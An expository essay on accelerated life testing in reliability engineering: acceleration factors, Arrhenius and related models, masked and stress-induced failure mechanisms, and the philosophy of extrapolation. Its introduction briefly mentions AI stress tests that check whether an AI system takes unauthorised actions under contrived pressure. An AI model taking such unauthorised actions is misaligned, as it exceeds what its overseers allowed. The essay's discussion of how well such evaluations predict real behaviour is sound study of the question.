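# Accelerated life testing and whether AI stress tests preserve the failure mechanism

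## How a short test under high stress predicts a long life

Reliability engineers use accelerated life testing to estimate, within weeks or months, how many years a product will last in ordinary use. They run samples hotter, at a higher voltage, in damper air or more often than a customer would. They record when the samples fail, then use a mathematical model to calculate when the product would fail under normal conditions. Makers of microchips, insulation, adhesives and paints have relied on such tests for decades. The prediction requires that the samples fail in the same way as products in ordinary use.

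Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, illustrate the need for accelerated testing with a communications satellite. Its construction schedule may leave eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. At normal temperature and voltage, nearly all of them would survive the test, so engineers would learn almost nothing about how they would hold up in later years. Testing more components helps mainly by producing more failures. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the precision of an estimate depends on how many units fail and hardly at all on how many are tested, so 5 failures among 10 units give a more precise estimate than 2 among 1,000. Engineers measure the failure rates of memory chips in parts per million per thousand hours. At a rate of ten per million, testing 1,000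 chips for eight months would produce about 0.06 failures on average.

A *failure mode* is the way a failure shows itself, such as a short circuit. A *failure mechanism* is the process that produces it, such as a conducting filament that grows across an insulator until it joins two wires. One mode can have several mechanisms, since a short circuit can also happen because insulation has weakened with age. Engineering texts often use the two terms loosely, which causes trouble. *Use conditions* are the ordinary conditions that the prediction is for, and the *accelerating variable* is the quantity that the tester raises above its ordinary level to make failures happen sooner. The *acceleration factor* for a given mechanism is the time to failure in use divided by the time to failure under test. If a glued joint lasts 20,000 hours in service and 1,000 hours in an oven, the factor is 20. A second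 mechanism in the same joint will generally respond to heat differently and have its own factor. In a highly accelerated life test (HALT), engineers raise the stress until something breaks in order to find weaknesses, rather than to estimate an acceleration factor.

Developers now apply the same reasoning to AI. An *AI stress test* puts an AI system under unusual pressure, temptation or attack to see whether it misbehaves. Developers have much the same motive as the satellite builders, since a serious failure may be too rare in ordinary use for anyone to observe before release. But an unauthorised action under contrived pressure is a guide to ordinary use only to the extent that the same process would produce it there. It is also far from obvious what would correspond to degrees Celsius or hours in an AI system.

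### Running a product more often, and running it harder

The simplest way to shorten a test is to cut out the idle time. Escobar and Meeker describe a washing machine bearing with a median life of 12 years, or about 5,000 loads, in a household that does 8 loads a week. A laboratory that runs 16 loads a day, or 112 a week, reaches 5,000 loads in roughly 10 months. The acceleration factor is the ratio of the two use rates, 112/8 = 14. Useful results can arrive within weeks because the test can end before every bearing fails.

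Each wash in the laboratory is meant to be an ordinary wash, run sooner after the last one than it would be at home. Predicting a machine's life from these washes assumes that bearings fail after the same number of loads however closely the loads follow one another, which engineers call *reciprocity*. This held approximately in one test of electrical insulation, where raising the frequency of the applied voltage from 60 to 412 cycles a second shortened life by a factor of about 6.9, the ratio of the frequencies. It does not hold for some other products. A toaster that has no time to cool between slices runs hotter than it would in a kitchen. Certain parts of copying machines last more cycles when the machine prints faster, so a fast test overestimates how many cycles they would last in ordinary use. Some products also deteriorate while they stand idle, and a test without idle time leaves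 that out. Where the number of cycles to failure depends on the rate, engineers often raise the ratio of use rates to a power *p*, which they estimate by testing at two or more rates.

A satellite component that already works day and night has little idle time to remove, so the tester has to raise the stress. This can affect the component in two ways. Heat and humidity speed up the chemical processes that age it. Voltage, pressure or vibration can push the load on it closer to its strength, and a unit fails when its strength drops below the load. A high voltage may do both at once, which makes its effect hard to model.

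Converting test results back to ordinary life is also harder than with use rate, where it only meant counting the bearing's loads. A hot component requires a law that relates temperature to the speed of deterioration, usually the one that the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius found by observation in the late 1800s.

### From a reaction rate to an acceleration factor

The Arrhenius relation gives the rate *R* of a simple chemical reaction at absolute temperature *T*:

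$$R(T) = \gamma_0 \exp\left(-\frac{E_a}{kT}\right)$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is a constant of the material and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. $E_a$ is the *activation energy*, which in a one-step reaction is the minimum energy needed for the reaction to occur. The higher the activation energy, the more steeply the rate rises with temperature.

To get from a rate to a lifetime, suppose that a single reaction does the damage and that a unit fails when the damage *D* reaches a fixed level $D_f$. In the simplest kinetics the damage approaches a ceiling $D_\infty$ along the curve

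$$D(t) = D_\infty\left[1 - e^{-R(T)\,t}\right]$$

Setting $D(t)$ equal to $D_f$ and solving for *t* gives the time to failure:

$$t(T) = -\frac{1}{R(T)}\,\ln\left(1 - \frac{D_f}{D_\infty}\right)$$

Nothing inside the logarithm depends on temperature. Lifetime is therefore inversely proportional to the reaction rate, and dividing the lifetime in use by the lifetime under test leaves

$$AF = \frac{t(T_{use})}{t(T_{test})} = \frac{R(T_{test})}{R(T_{use})} = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{use}} - \frac{1}{T_{test}}\right)\right]$$

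The constant $\gamma_0$ and the failure threshold both cancel, so an engineer who knows the two temperatures needs only the activation energy.

The standard way to find the activation energy is to plot the logarithm of the lifetime against 1/*T*, which gives a straight line with slope $E_a/k$. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025), on electronics for a neutrino detector, describes the usual procedure, in which testers run a component to failure at several raised temperatures and fit the line by regression. The resulting number is seldom a true energy barrier. Real degradation tends to have several steps, each with its own rate and activation energy, and the Arrhenius form describes the whole process only if one slow step controls the pace throughout the temperature range. Escobar and Meeker consider this a strong assumption that engineers can rarely verify in full,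 and they prefer the term "quasi-activation energy".

The worked example is a power element held together by adhesive. It is designed for use at 50 °C (323.15 K), and the proposed test runs at 120 °C (393.15 K). For these temperatures, the coefficient of the activation energy $E_a$ in the exponent is 6.39 per electronvolt, so the acceleration factor is $e^{6.39 E_a}$. Earlier experience with the product put the activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The factor is 12.9 at 0.4 eV, 24.5 at 0.5 eV, and 46.4 at 0.6 eV.

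Suppose a bond lasts 1,000 hours in the oven. Its predicted life in ordinary use is 12,900 hours, or about a year and a half, with the lowest activation energy, 2.8 years with the middle value, and 5.3 years with the highest. The oven data are the same in all three cases, but an uncertainty of 0.1 eV on either side of the central value makes the longest prediction 3.6 times the shortest.

Because $E_a$ sits in an exponent, each extra 0.1 eV multiplies the bond's predicted life by the same factor, 1.9. This factor grows with the gap between test and use temperatures, so a hotter test saves time but makes the prediction less certain. For a part tested at 125 °C and used at 25 °C, NIST gives an acceleration factor of 133 if the activation energy is 0.5 eV and 17,597 if it is 1.0 eV. Over that gap, an error of 0.1 eV changes the predicted life by a factor of 2.7. Both activation energies lie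 well within the range that NIST calls typical, from 0.3 or 0.4 eV up to 1.5 or more, so a textbook value for "electronics" cannot replace one measured for the specific failure mechanism.

Overestimating is more dangerous than underestimating, because it makes the product look more durable than it is. The formula gives a single number with no margin of error. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026), a study of LED lamps that can last more than 60,000 hours, criticizes the method for this and replaces the single number with a probability distribution, so that the maintenance plan reflects uncertainty about the parameters. This is an improvement, but it covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the formula. It keeps the Arrhenius form and the underlying assumption that the failure mechanism doesn't change.

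### Stress as a change of clock

So far each product has had one lifetime. In fact units off the same production line fail at different ages, and a manufacturer often cares most about the early failures, say the age by which 1 per cent of units have failed. The *scale-accelerated failure-time model* deals with the spread by means of a single assumption. If $T(x)$ is the lifetime of a unit at stress *x*, and $T(x_U)$ its lifetime under use conditions, then

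$$T(x) = \frac{T(x_U)}{AF(x)}$$

The acceleration factor is the same for units that fail early and units that fail late. Suppose that at 120 °C a tenth of the bonds have failed by 500 hours and half by 1,000. With a factor of 24.5, a tenth will have failed by 12,250 hours at 50 °C, and half by 24,500. Higher stress shortens all lifetimes by the same factor without changing the shape of their distribution, so an engineer could relabel the time axis on the graph of oven failures and use it for ordinary service.

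The Arrhenius derivation above already has this property. Its acceleration factor does not depend on $D_f/D_\infty$, so units that can bear different amounts of damage all fail sooner by the same factor, provided the same reaction causes the damage in each.

Under this model, raising the stress changes only one parameter of the usual lifetime distributions. Many electronic parts have *lognormal* lifetimes, so the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. Higher stress shifts the centre of that curve down by ln *AF* without changing its width. In the *Weibull* distribution, which is also common, the scale parameter is divided by *AF* and the shape parameter stays the same. Results from different stress levels should then fall on roughly parallel lines when plotted on suitable graph paper, and engineers use this to check whether the distribution has the same shape at every stress level.

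Converting failure rates takes more care than converting lifetimes. The failure rate in use at age *t* is the rate under test at the earlier age *t*/*AF*, divided by *AF*. If the rate is constant over a product's life, dividing by *AF* is enough. If parts wear out, the rate climbs with age, and dividing the test rate at the same age by the *AF* of 24.5 gives the wrong answer. For a Weibull distribution with shape parameter 2, where the rate rises in proportion to age, the correct divisor is 24.5 squared, or about 600.

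*Semiconductor Device Reliability Failure Models* (Blish and Durrant, 2000), a reference report for a consortium of chip makers, lists the "hidden" assumptions behind any acceleration factor. The failure times at each stress level must come from a single population, without a weak batch mixed into a sound one. Their spread must be the same at both stress levels. The comparison must use equal percentages of failures, so the median failure time at one level is compared with the median at the other, not with the first failure. Enough units must also fail for engineers to establish what caused the failures.

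Equal spread is the assumption that most often fails. In metal fatigue, lifetimes typically scatter more widely at low stress than at high. Escobar and Meeker discuss superalloy data with weak evidence of this change, but still recommend allowing for it because assuming a constant spread could overstate life at low stress. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (Konar, Jat and colleagues, 2026) lets the Weibull shape parameter vary with temperature and voltage. No single acceleration factor then applies, because the factor for the first per cent of failures differs from the factor for the fiftieth.

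### Relations for other stresses

Testers also raise quantities other than temperature. Engineers use similar relations for these, each developed for a particular kind of damage. In the table, the subscript *U* marks the value under use conditions, and *A* stands for the Arrhenius factor derived above. The exponents come from Escobar and Meeker and from Blish and Durrant.

| Relation | Accelerating variable | Mechanism it serves | Acceleration factor | Typical exponent |
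|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyring | Temperature; added terms can bring in voltage or humidity | Chemical reactions, diffusion, corrosion | $(T/T_U)^m \times A$ | *m* from 0 to 1 |
| Inverse power | Voltage, pressure | Loss of electrical strength in insulation | $(V/V_U)^n$ | *n* about 9 for one generator insulation |
| Coffin–Manson | Size of the temperature swing, $\Delta T$ | Fatigue cracks from repeated heating and cooling | $(\Delta T/\Delta T_U)^q$ | *q* 1–3 for solder, 6–9 for brittle materials |
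| Peck | Relative humidity and temperature | Corrosion of aluminium in packaged chips | $(RH/RH_U)^N \times A$ | *N* about 2.7 |
| Black | Current density and temperature | Electromigration: the current drags metal atoms along a conductor until gaps open | $(J/J_U)^N \times A$ | *N* from 1 to 2 |

The Eyring relation has a basis in physical theory that the Arrhenius relation lacked at first, but the two give similar results over the temperatures of a practical test. For a fault in a chip's metal layers with an activation energy of 1.2 eV, tested at 160 °C for use at 90 °C, the Arrhenius factor is 491 and the Eyring factor is 586, or 19 per cent higher. The gap is smaller in practice because an engineer who fits the Eyring relation to data will get a lower activation energy than the Arrhenius relation would give.

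The inverse power relation has no comparable foundation. Engineers use it because it has fitted many sets of data. The Coffin–Manson relation also began as an empirical rule, for parts in the hot section of jet engines. Blish and Durrant apply it to a wire bond that goes through a 20 °C temperature swing once a day in an office computer, or an 80 °C swing four times a day in a car. With an exponent of 4, each cycle in the car does 256 times as much damage as one in the office. The car also has four times as many cycles, so the bond should last about a thousand times longer in the office.

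Multiplying factors this way is common practice, and it is valid if the effect of one stress does not depend on the level of the other. The product can quickly become very large. Peck's 1986 paper, *Comprehensive Model for Humidity Testing Correlation*, drew on 61 results for chips in epoxy packages and proposed that 20 hours at 140 °C and 100 per cent humidity could replace the customary 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85 per cent, a 50-fold reduction in test time. Peck's relation, with an exponent of 2.7 and an activation energy of 0.8 eV, gives a factor of 49. Both of those conditions are severe tests, but Blish and Durrant extend the relation to ordinary use. They compare a test chamber at 130 °C and 85 per cent humidity with the inside of an office computer at 50 °C and 10 per cent, and obtain factors of 323 for humidity, 210 for temperature and 1.2 for a slightly higher voltage. The product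 is about 81,000, which would make one hour in the chamber equal to nine years in the office.

Such a figure may not be reliable. According to the same report, the industry has no consensus on the effect of humidity because it lacks data below 85 per cent. Peck claimed that his formula was valid down to somewhat below 30 per cent, still well above 10. R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, wrote in 1991 that acceleration factors of 10 are not unreasonable, but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic." By that standard, even the adhesive bond's factor of 24.5 is rather high. Industry practice is more liberal. JEDEC, the standards body for microelectronics, publishes a list of failure mechanisms with their activation energies or acceleration factors, for engineers who must estimate failure rates from accelerated tests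 alone.

None of these relations describes a whole product. Caruso and Dasgupta (1998), in *A Fundamental Overview of Accelerated-Testing Analytic Models*, emphasize that each one covers a particular kind of change in a particular material under particular loads. A circuit board contains many materials that age at different rates, so the engineer has to evaluate it with several, possibly competing, models. They add that exaggerated conditions can magnify the consequences of a wrong assumption.

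### Extrapolating in stress and in time

Every accelerated test uses data from high stress to predict life at a lower stress. Escobar and Meeker give the example of a new mica-based insulation for generators, designed for 120 volts per millimetre. Engineers tested 75 electrodes, 15 at each of five levels between 170 and 220 volts per millimetre, and stopped after 6,480 hours. By then 36 had failed, none of them at the lowest level. The best estimate was that life falls as the ninth power of voltage stress, so the insulation would last about 23 times as long at 120 volts per millimetre as at 170. By that estimate, the 15 electrodes at the lowest test level had survived the equivalent of 17 years of service. With an exponent of 7 instead of 9, the equivalent would be about 8 years, and with 11 it would be about 34.

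More data can pin down the exponent, but the form of the relation is harder to establish, because two formulas may agree at the stresses tested and diverge at lower ones. In tests of springs, which ended at 5 million cycles, engineers wanted to estimate when a tenth of the springs would fail under a much gentler compression. If the logarithm of life depends on the logarithm of the compression, as is usual in work on fatigue, the estimate is 900 million cycles. If it depends on the compression itself, the estimate is 84 million. The data favoured the logarithm of the compression but did not rule out the alternative, and the engineers' experience with similar materials settled the choice.

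Such departures are hard to detect from the test alone, because nothing fails near use conditions to contradict the formula. A simulation can supply lifetimes for those conditions. *Solute-Aware Stochastic Korhonen Model of Electromigration in Wide vs Near-Bamboo Al-Cu Lines* (2026) simulates thin aluminium conductors on a chip, some alloyed with copper. It fits Black's relation to simulated failures at 250 and 300 °C and compares 72 predictions for milder conditions with the simulated lifetimes there. Twelve predictions were more than 10 per cent too long, the worst by a factor of 2.33, and all twelve were for lines with 2 per cent copper by weight. In one group of these lines, the activation energy was 0.89 eV between 250 and 300 °C but only 0.68 eV between 150 and 200 °C, so the value from the hot tests did not apply at the lower temperatures. Real conductors may behave differently from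 simulated ones, but the size of the error is consistent with the calculation for the adhesive bond.

The Arrhenius relation can fail at quite mild temperatures. *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026) re-examines measurements of how a biological product in storage loses its antigenicity, the property by which antibodies recognise it. Samples kept at 45 °C departed from the relation, so including them in an ordinary Arrhenius fit could make the prediction for cooler storage inaccurate.

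Most tests also extrapolate in time. Under the scale-accelerated model, a test of length *L* covers the first *AF* × *L* of ordinary life, and anything later lies beyond the data. Suppose the satellite's builders had eight months and a component that behaved like the adhesive bond at 120 °C. With a factor of 24.5, the test would cover about 16 years of service, enough for a 15-year mission. With a factor of 12.9, it would cover only 8.6 years, and the engineers would have to predict failures between then and year 15 by extending the curve they had chosen for the life distribution past the last observation. An error in the activation energy therefore also changes how much of the mission the test covers.

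Sometimes no unit fails during the test. In a study of light-emitting diodes that Escobar and Meeker describe, the analysts counted a diode as failed once its light had dropped to 60 per cent of the initial level. They ran diodes at two levels of current and six temperatures, and none had dimmed that far when the test ended. So they plotted each diode's output against the square root of time, drew a straight line through the points, extended it to find when the light would reach 60 per cent, and treated that time as the failure time. They used these projected failure times to estimate how long the diodes would last at 20 °C and 20 milliamperes.

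## What it means for the failure mechanism to stay the same

Escobar and Meeker report that the analysts who made the diode estimate dropped the diodes tested at 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, the highest levels of heat and current, because a new failure mode had appeared there. When engineers first tried to include these data, they got physically impossible estimates of life in ordinary use. The diodes under the harshest conditions were deteriorating differently from the others, so no single formula could describe both.

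Textbooks deal with this danger in a sentence. Maghsoodloo's course notes, *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT)*, give a typical version, in which the mechanism under test is similar to the one in normal operation "except for a multiplicative factor". This does not explain what makes two mechanisms the same, or what else must be true before a test result can be used to predict a product's life.

### The condition and the inference

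An engineer can compare two failure mechanisms by describing each as a chain of steps that begins with something in the product's surroundings and ends in failure. On a damp circuit board, for instance, moisture seeps in, metal dissolves, and a filament of that metal grows until it reaches the next conductor. The mechanism in the test is the same as the one in use if the same steps happen in the same order, so that the added stress only speeds them up.

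An Arrhenius prediction also requires that the same slow step limit the rate of failure at both temperatures. Suppose moisture entry is the slowest step in a cool office, but filament growth is the slowest in a test chamber. The same steps lead to failure in both places, but the activation energy measured in the chamber is that of filament growth, so it gives the wrong acceleration factor for the office.

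The *same-mechanism condition* is the requirement that the failures seen under stress and those to be predicted in use come from the same mechanism. To predict how long a product will last, an engineer needs this and more. For a mechanism M, the whole inference has four premises:

1. M causes failures in ordinary use.
2. M causes the failures in the test.
3. No other mechanism causes failures in use during the period of the prediction.
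4. The engineer knows how the speed of M depends on stress, all the way from the test level down to the use level.

If all four premises are true, life in use equals life under test multiplied by M's acceleration factor. Premises 1 and 2 together are the same-mechanism condition.

The evidence for the four is uneven. Engineers can open the failed units to find out what happened in the test, and run the test at several stress levels to learn part of how M responds. But they have less evidence about whether M or any other mechanism acts in ordinary use, because hardly any units have failed under those conditions yet.

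### Why matching failure modes are not enough

Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must generate the same failure mode that occurs in the field. If "mode" is taken strictly, to mean the failure as seen from outside, this is necessary but too weak to ensure that the mechanism is the same.

In an LED lamp, the light-emitting package dims slowly, while the driver that powers it tends to fail suddenly. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* counts a package as failed when its light drops below 70 per cent of the original level. Suppose a technician applied this limit to whole lamps and recorded only when each one crossed it. A worn package and a dead driver would look the same in the record. An oven test might produce mostly worn packages while customers had mostly dead drivers, but both sets of records would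 show the same failure mode.

The same problem arises in tests that track a material property such as strength. In a presentation on accelerated ageing, Michael Sepe criticises the usual protocols for assuming that any change in the property comes from the mechanism under study. Several mechanisms may contribute, and testers do not separate them. One mechanism can also produce different failure modes. Corrosion, for example, can eat through a wire and break a circuit, or leave a deposit that joins two wires and causes a short. A difference in mode therefore does not prove a difference in mechanism, and engineers have to examine the failed parts to identify the mechanism.

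### Mechanisms that appear only under stress

A *stress-induced mechanism* acts at test levels but not in use. The discarded diodes are one example, and Escobar and Meeker describe another in mylar-polyurethane insulation for high-performance electromagnets. The designers wanted to know the insulation's life at 50 kilovolts per millimetre and tested it at five levels from 100.3 to 361.4. At the four lower levels, the logarithm of life decreased roughly linearly with the logarithm of voltage, as the inverse power relation predicts. The results at 361.4, more than seven times the design level, did not fit the line. Insulation engineers thought the cause was probably heat buildup in the material, which was not important at lower voltages, and the analysts left that level out.

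Such data can make a product look more durable than it is. The adhesive bond lasts 1,000 hours at 120 °C. With an activation energy of 0.5 eV, it should last 351 hours at 150 °C and 2.8 years at the use temperature of 50 °C. But suppose the adhesive softens at 150 °C, which it never does in service, and the bond fails after 150 hours. An engineer who draws a line through the two test results will get an activation energy of 0.91 eV and predict a life of more than 37 years at 50 °C. The early failure at 150 °C makes the line steeper, so extending it to 50 °C gives a longer predicted life.

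The error can also go the other way. In an analysis of data related to the diode study, the analysts added a term that let the effect of temperature depend on the current, because it improved the fit at the highest levels. Outside the range of the data, the fitted surface reversed direction, so the model predicted shorter lives in ordinary use than under test. The analysts could tell that this was nonsense, but a wrong prediction of 37 years for an adhesive bond might well have gone unnoticed.

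It is not always clear whether the mechanism has changed. Maghsoodloo reproduces a test of motor insulation designed for 180 °C, with ten units each at 190, 220, 240 and 260 °C. The standard deviation of the lifetimes was between 14 and 17 per cent of the mean at the three lower temperatures, but 39 per cent at 260 °C, and Maghsoodloo concludes that a different mechanism was at work there. That may be right, but a second mechanism acting alongside the first could only have made units fail earlier, and one unit at 260 °C outlasted nine of the ten at 240 °C. Either the extra heat also slowed the original mechanism, or the units differed for some other reason. This uncertainty has little effect on the prediction, because the coolest test was only ten degrees above the design temperature. Omitting the 260 °C group raises the predicted mean life from about 11,500 hours to over 12,000.

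Stress-induced failures can mislead designers as well as statisticians. Escobar and Meeker cite a case in which a manufacturer spent heavily to remove a failure mode that high stress had caused and that would never have occurred in actual use.

### Mechanisms that stress hides

A *masked mechanism* matters in use but stays hidden in the test because another mechanism causes failure first. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warn in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that extrapolation from accelerated tests has "many dangerous pitfalls". Masking is a pitfall that is particularly hard to notice because the test data can look perfect.

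An invented product has two failure mechanisms and is tested at 120 °C for use at 50 °C. Mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.0 eV and causes failure after 1,000 hours in the test. Mechanism B has an activation energy of 0.3 eV and would cause failure after 5,000 hours, but A destroys the unit first. The acceleration factor between these temperatures is 598 for A and 6.8 for B. The table shows how long the product would last if each mechanism acted alone.

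| Temperature | Life under A alone | Life under B alone | What fails the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 °C | 240 hours | 3,260 hours | A |
| 120 °C | 1,000 hours | 5,000 hours | A |
| 100 °C | 4,870 hours | 8,040 hours | A |
| 92 °C | about 10,000 hours | about 10,000 hours | A or B |
| 50 °C | 598,000 hours (68 years) | 34,000 hours (3.9 years) | B |

Tests at 100, 120 and 140 °C would put the failures on a perfectly straight Arrhenius line with a slope of 1.0 eV, and an engineer would predict a life of 68 years. This prediction is correct for A, which acts in use, caused the test failures, and has a known response to heat. But the engineer wrongly assumed that nothing else mattered in use, and the product fails after 3.9 years.

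A hotter test would widen A's lead. B would come first only below about 92 °C, where both mechanisms take about 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. Satellite builders with eight months available would have to test at about 98 °C or above to have failures to study, and A still comes first at 98 °C. In general, heat hides mechanisms with low activation energies because it speeds them up least, and these mechanisms matter more as the temperature falls.

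Real units vary, so a few might fail from B even at 120 °C. Suppose both lifetimes are lognormal, with the values above as medians, and about two thirds of units fall within a factor of 1.65 of the median. Then B would come first in about one unit in 90. A test of ten units would have an 89 per cent chance of showing no failures from B. A test of a hundred would be expected to produce about one, which an engineer may be tempted to dismiss as a defective sample.

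### Two reactions that do the same damage

Mechanisms A and B raced each other, and each could destroy the unit alone. Two reactions can also contribute to the same damage, as when heat and oxygen both weaken a plastic. Escobar and Meeker write the total damage as a sum of two terms, each of which approaches its own ceiling at its own rate:

$$D(t) = D_{1\infty}\left[1 - e^{-R_1(T)\,t}\right] + D_{2\infty}\left[1 - e^{-R_2(T)\,t}\right]$$

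Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates of the two reactions at temperature *T*. If both rates rise by the same factor when the temperature goes up, heating still only rescales time. If the activation energies differ, the share of damage from each reaction changes with temperature, and the acceleration factor depends on how much damage counts as failure.

Suppose the two reactions have the activation energies of A and B, and both are far from their ceilings, so that damage builds up at a steady rate. At 120 °C, the first alone would take 1,000 hours to do the critical damage and the second alone would take 5,000. Together they take 833 hours. An engineer who measured the slope of the Arrhenius line near 120 °C would find about 0.88 eV, an average weighted toward the faster reaction, and would predict a life of 27 years at 50 °C. The true life is 3.7 years, because at 50 °C the reaction with the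 low activation energy does nearly all the damage and the local slope is only 0.34 eV.

When the steps happen one after another, the error tends to be on the safe side. The slowest step determines the overall rate, and as the temperature falls, the step with the highest activation energy slows the most and may become the slowest. If it does, an engineer who extrapolates the gentler slope from the hot tests will predict a shorter life than the product has. The direction of the error therefore depends on how the reactions are connected, which is hard to determine from lifetimes measured over a narrow range of temperatures.

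### Mechanisms that stress slows down

The acceleration factor of a mechanism can also be less than one. Humid chambers speed up corrosion, but some products fail because they dry out, and Escobar and Meeker note that lowering the humidity accelerates tests for these products. If a product can fail either by corroding or by drying out, a humid test speeds up the corrosion and slows the drying.

Temperature can work this way too. In older transistors, fast-moving electrons do more damage to the insulating layer at low temperatures, because they collide less often with the vibrating atoms of the crystal and gain more energy. This *hot-carrier* damage behaves as if it had a negative activation energy. With a value of −0.1 eV, the acceleration factor between 50 and 120 °C would be 0.53, and a transistor would last nearly twice as long in the oven as in service. A test that only heated the transistors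 would not reveal the problem.

The copier parts that last more cycles at high printing rates are a milder case. Suppose a laboratory prints ten times as fast as an office and the exponent *p* for use rate is 0.8. The part's life in calendar time is then shorter in the laboratory by a factor of 6.3 instead of 10. An engineer who assumed a fixed number of cycles to failure would overestimate its life in the office by 58 per cent.

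### Several mechanisms in one model

One might conclude from all this that acceleration models hold only if a single mechanism acts. That is too strict. Quality Progress (2020), a magazine for quality engineers, describes accelerated life testing for products with "a well-understood failure mode (or modes)", and statisticians have a standard method for the plural case, known as *competing risks*. They imagine that each unit has a separate lifetime for every mechanism and fails when the shortest one runs out. If the mechanisms act independently, the chance that a unit survives to age *t* in use is the product of the chances that it survives each:

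$$S_{use}(t) = S_A\left(\frac{t}{AF_A}\right) \times S_B\left(\frac{t}{AF_B}\right)$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the survival curves under test for mechanisms A and B, each acting alone, and each mechanism has its own acceleration factor. Five years of service for the invented product correspond to 73 hours of the test for A and about 6,400 hours for B. Over those five years, nearly every unit would survive A, but only 31 per cent would survive B. An engineer who knew only about A would have expected about one failure in ten million units.

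To estimate the separate curves, engineers must establish which mechanism caused each failure. If a unit fails from B after 900 hours, they know only that A would have taken longer than 900 hours to cause a failure, and they record the unit that way in the analysis of A. JMP, a maker of statistical software, demonstrates the method on transistors with two independent lognormal mechanisms and calculates an upper limit on the probability of failure at use conditions. The LED lamp study also models the two parts separately, with an Arrhenius relation for the package and a Weibull lifetime for the driver, then combines them into one state for the lamp.

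The assumption that the mechanisms are independent may be wrong, since a driver that runs hot as it wears out could also heat the package and make it dim faster. Engineers can't check this from failure times alone, because they see only whichever mechanism caused each unit to fail. The method also needs enough failures from every mechanism, and a hundred units of the invented product would supply about one from B. A separate test that disables A, or that raises another stress to which B responds more strongly, would be more informative. But an engineer would run that test only after suspecting that B existed.

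So the premise that no other mechanism matters in use can be relaxed, provided that the model includes each mechanism that does matter, with its own acceleration factor. A mechanism that nobody has thought of can still make the prediction wrong.

### When the mechanism is the same and the prediction is still wrong

Keeping the same failure mechanism is also not enough for a reliable extrapolation. In the spring tests, nobody suggested that a new mechanism would take over at gentle compression, yet the two formulas gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of ten.

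Escobar and Meeker point out that in fatigue from heating and cooling, temperature swings below some threshold may do little or no damage. A Coffin–Manson curve fitted to large swings has no such threshold, so it predicts a finite life for any swing, however small. If the swings in use are below the threshold, the process that cracked the joints in the laboratory hardly operates in service, which makes it stress-induced even though engineers understand it well. The error is harmless in this case because the joints last longer than predicted.

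According to Escobar and Meeker, data from accelerated tests have very little power to detect any but the most serious faults in a model. An engineer who trusts a model that fits well is therefore relying mostly on other knowledge, such as the chemistry of the material or the record of similar products.

### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have discussed the same problem in animal experiments. Researchers give a suspected carcinogen to rats because they cannot deliberately give it to people. The result applies to people only if the substance works the same way in both species, but a researcher who already knew how it worked in people would not need the rats. Daniel Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle* in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott reviews the book in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* with research on large language models in mind, and considers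 many problems in that research to be questions about the limits of extrapolation.

The satellite builders are in much the same position. Their eight-month test is a guide to year 12 only if the same mechanism causes failures in both. They need the test because they don't already know what will fail in year 12, and when.

One response is to assume that two cases are alike until there is reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this *simple induction* and finds it inadequate. Trott observes that it makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least, because they are unaware of any differences. Under this rule, an engineer who had never looked for mechanism B would be more justified in predicting 68 years than one who had looked and was unsure.

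Steel answers that partial knowledge of the target can be enough if it concerns the right part of the mechanism. In what he calls *comparative process tracing*, researchers work out the whole mechanism in the animal or model, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that a late stage is especially useful if every effect of the cause must pass through it. If the cause produces the same change at that stage in both systems, then either the earlier stages are alike or their differences do not matter.

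Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the product of this metabolism bound to DNA in the liver and led to a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without having to cause cancer in people or trace the whole process in a human body.

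An engineer can do something similar with the damp circuit board. After a year in an ordinary office, boards will not have failed, but if short filaments are already growing in them, moisture has entered and metal has dissolved as it did in the test chamber. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in ordinary use, and the engineer can get it long before knowing when the boards will fail.

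A shared mechanism is much weaker evidence that nothing else matters in use. Comparing how aflatoxin acts in rats and humans gives no estimate of how many cancers hepatitis B will cause, and a filament in a circuit board doesn't show the state of the solder. A shared mechanism also doesn't establish how fast it runs. Khosrowi distinguishes differences in a mechanism's structure from differences in the strength of its links, and comparative process tracing deals with structure. The aflatoxin research gave a rough indication of strength, since human cells showed more of the DNA damage than rat cells. Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower limit for humans, but adds that a sceptic could object to comparing human cells in a dish with cells in living rats. Such a lower limit is much less informative than an acceleration factor.

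Other philosophers disagree about how much Steel's reply achieves. Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss doubts whether the aflatoxin research escaped the circle at all. Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, considers Steel's the best analysis of extrapolation, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without tracing any process. Khosrowi's own objection is that policy makers usually have to predict the effect of something that has not yet happened. With aflatoxin, both the exposure and the cancers had already occurred in humans, and the task was to attribute one to the other. If nobody has distributed mosquito nets in a region, its health statistics cannot show whether people will hang them over their beds or use them for fishing. Distributing some nets to find out would mean running the experiment in the target, which brings back the circle.

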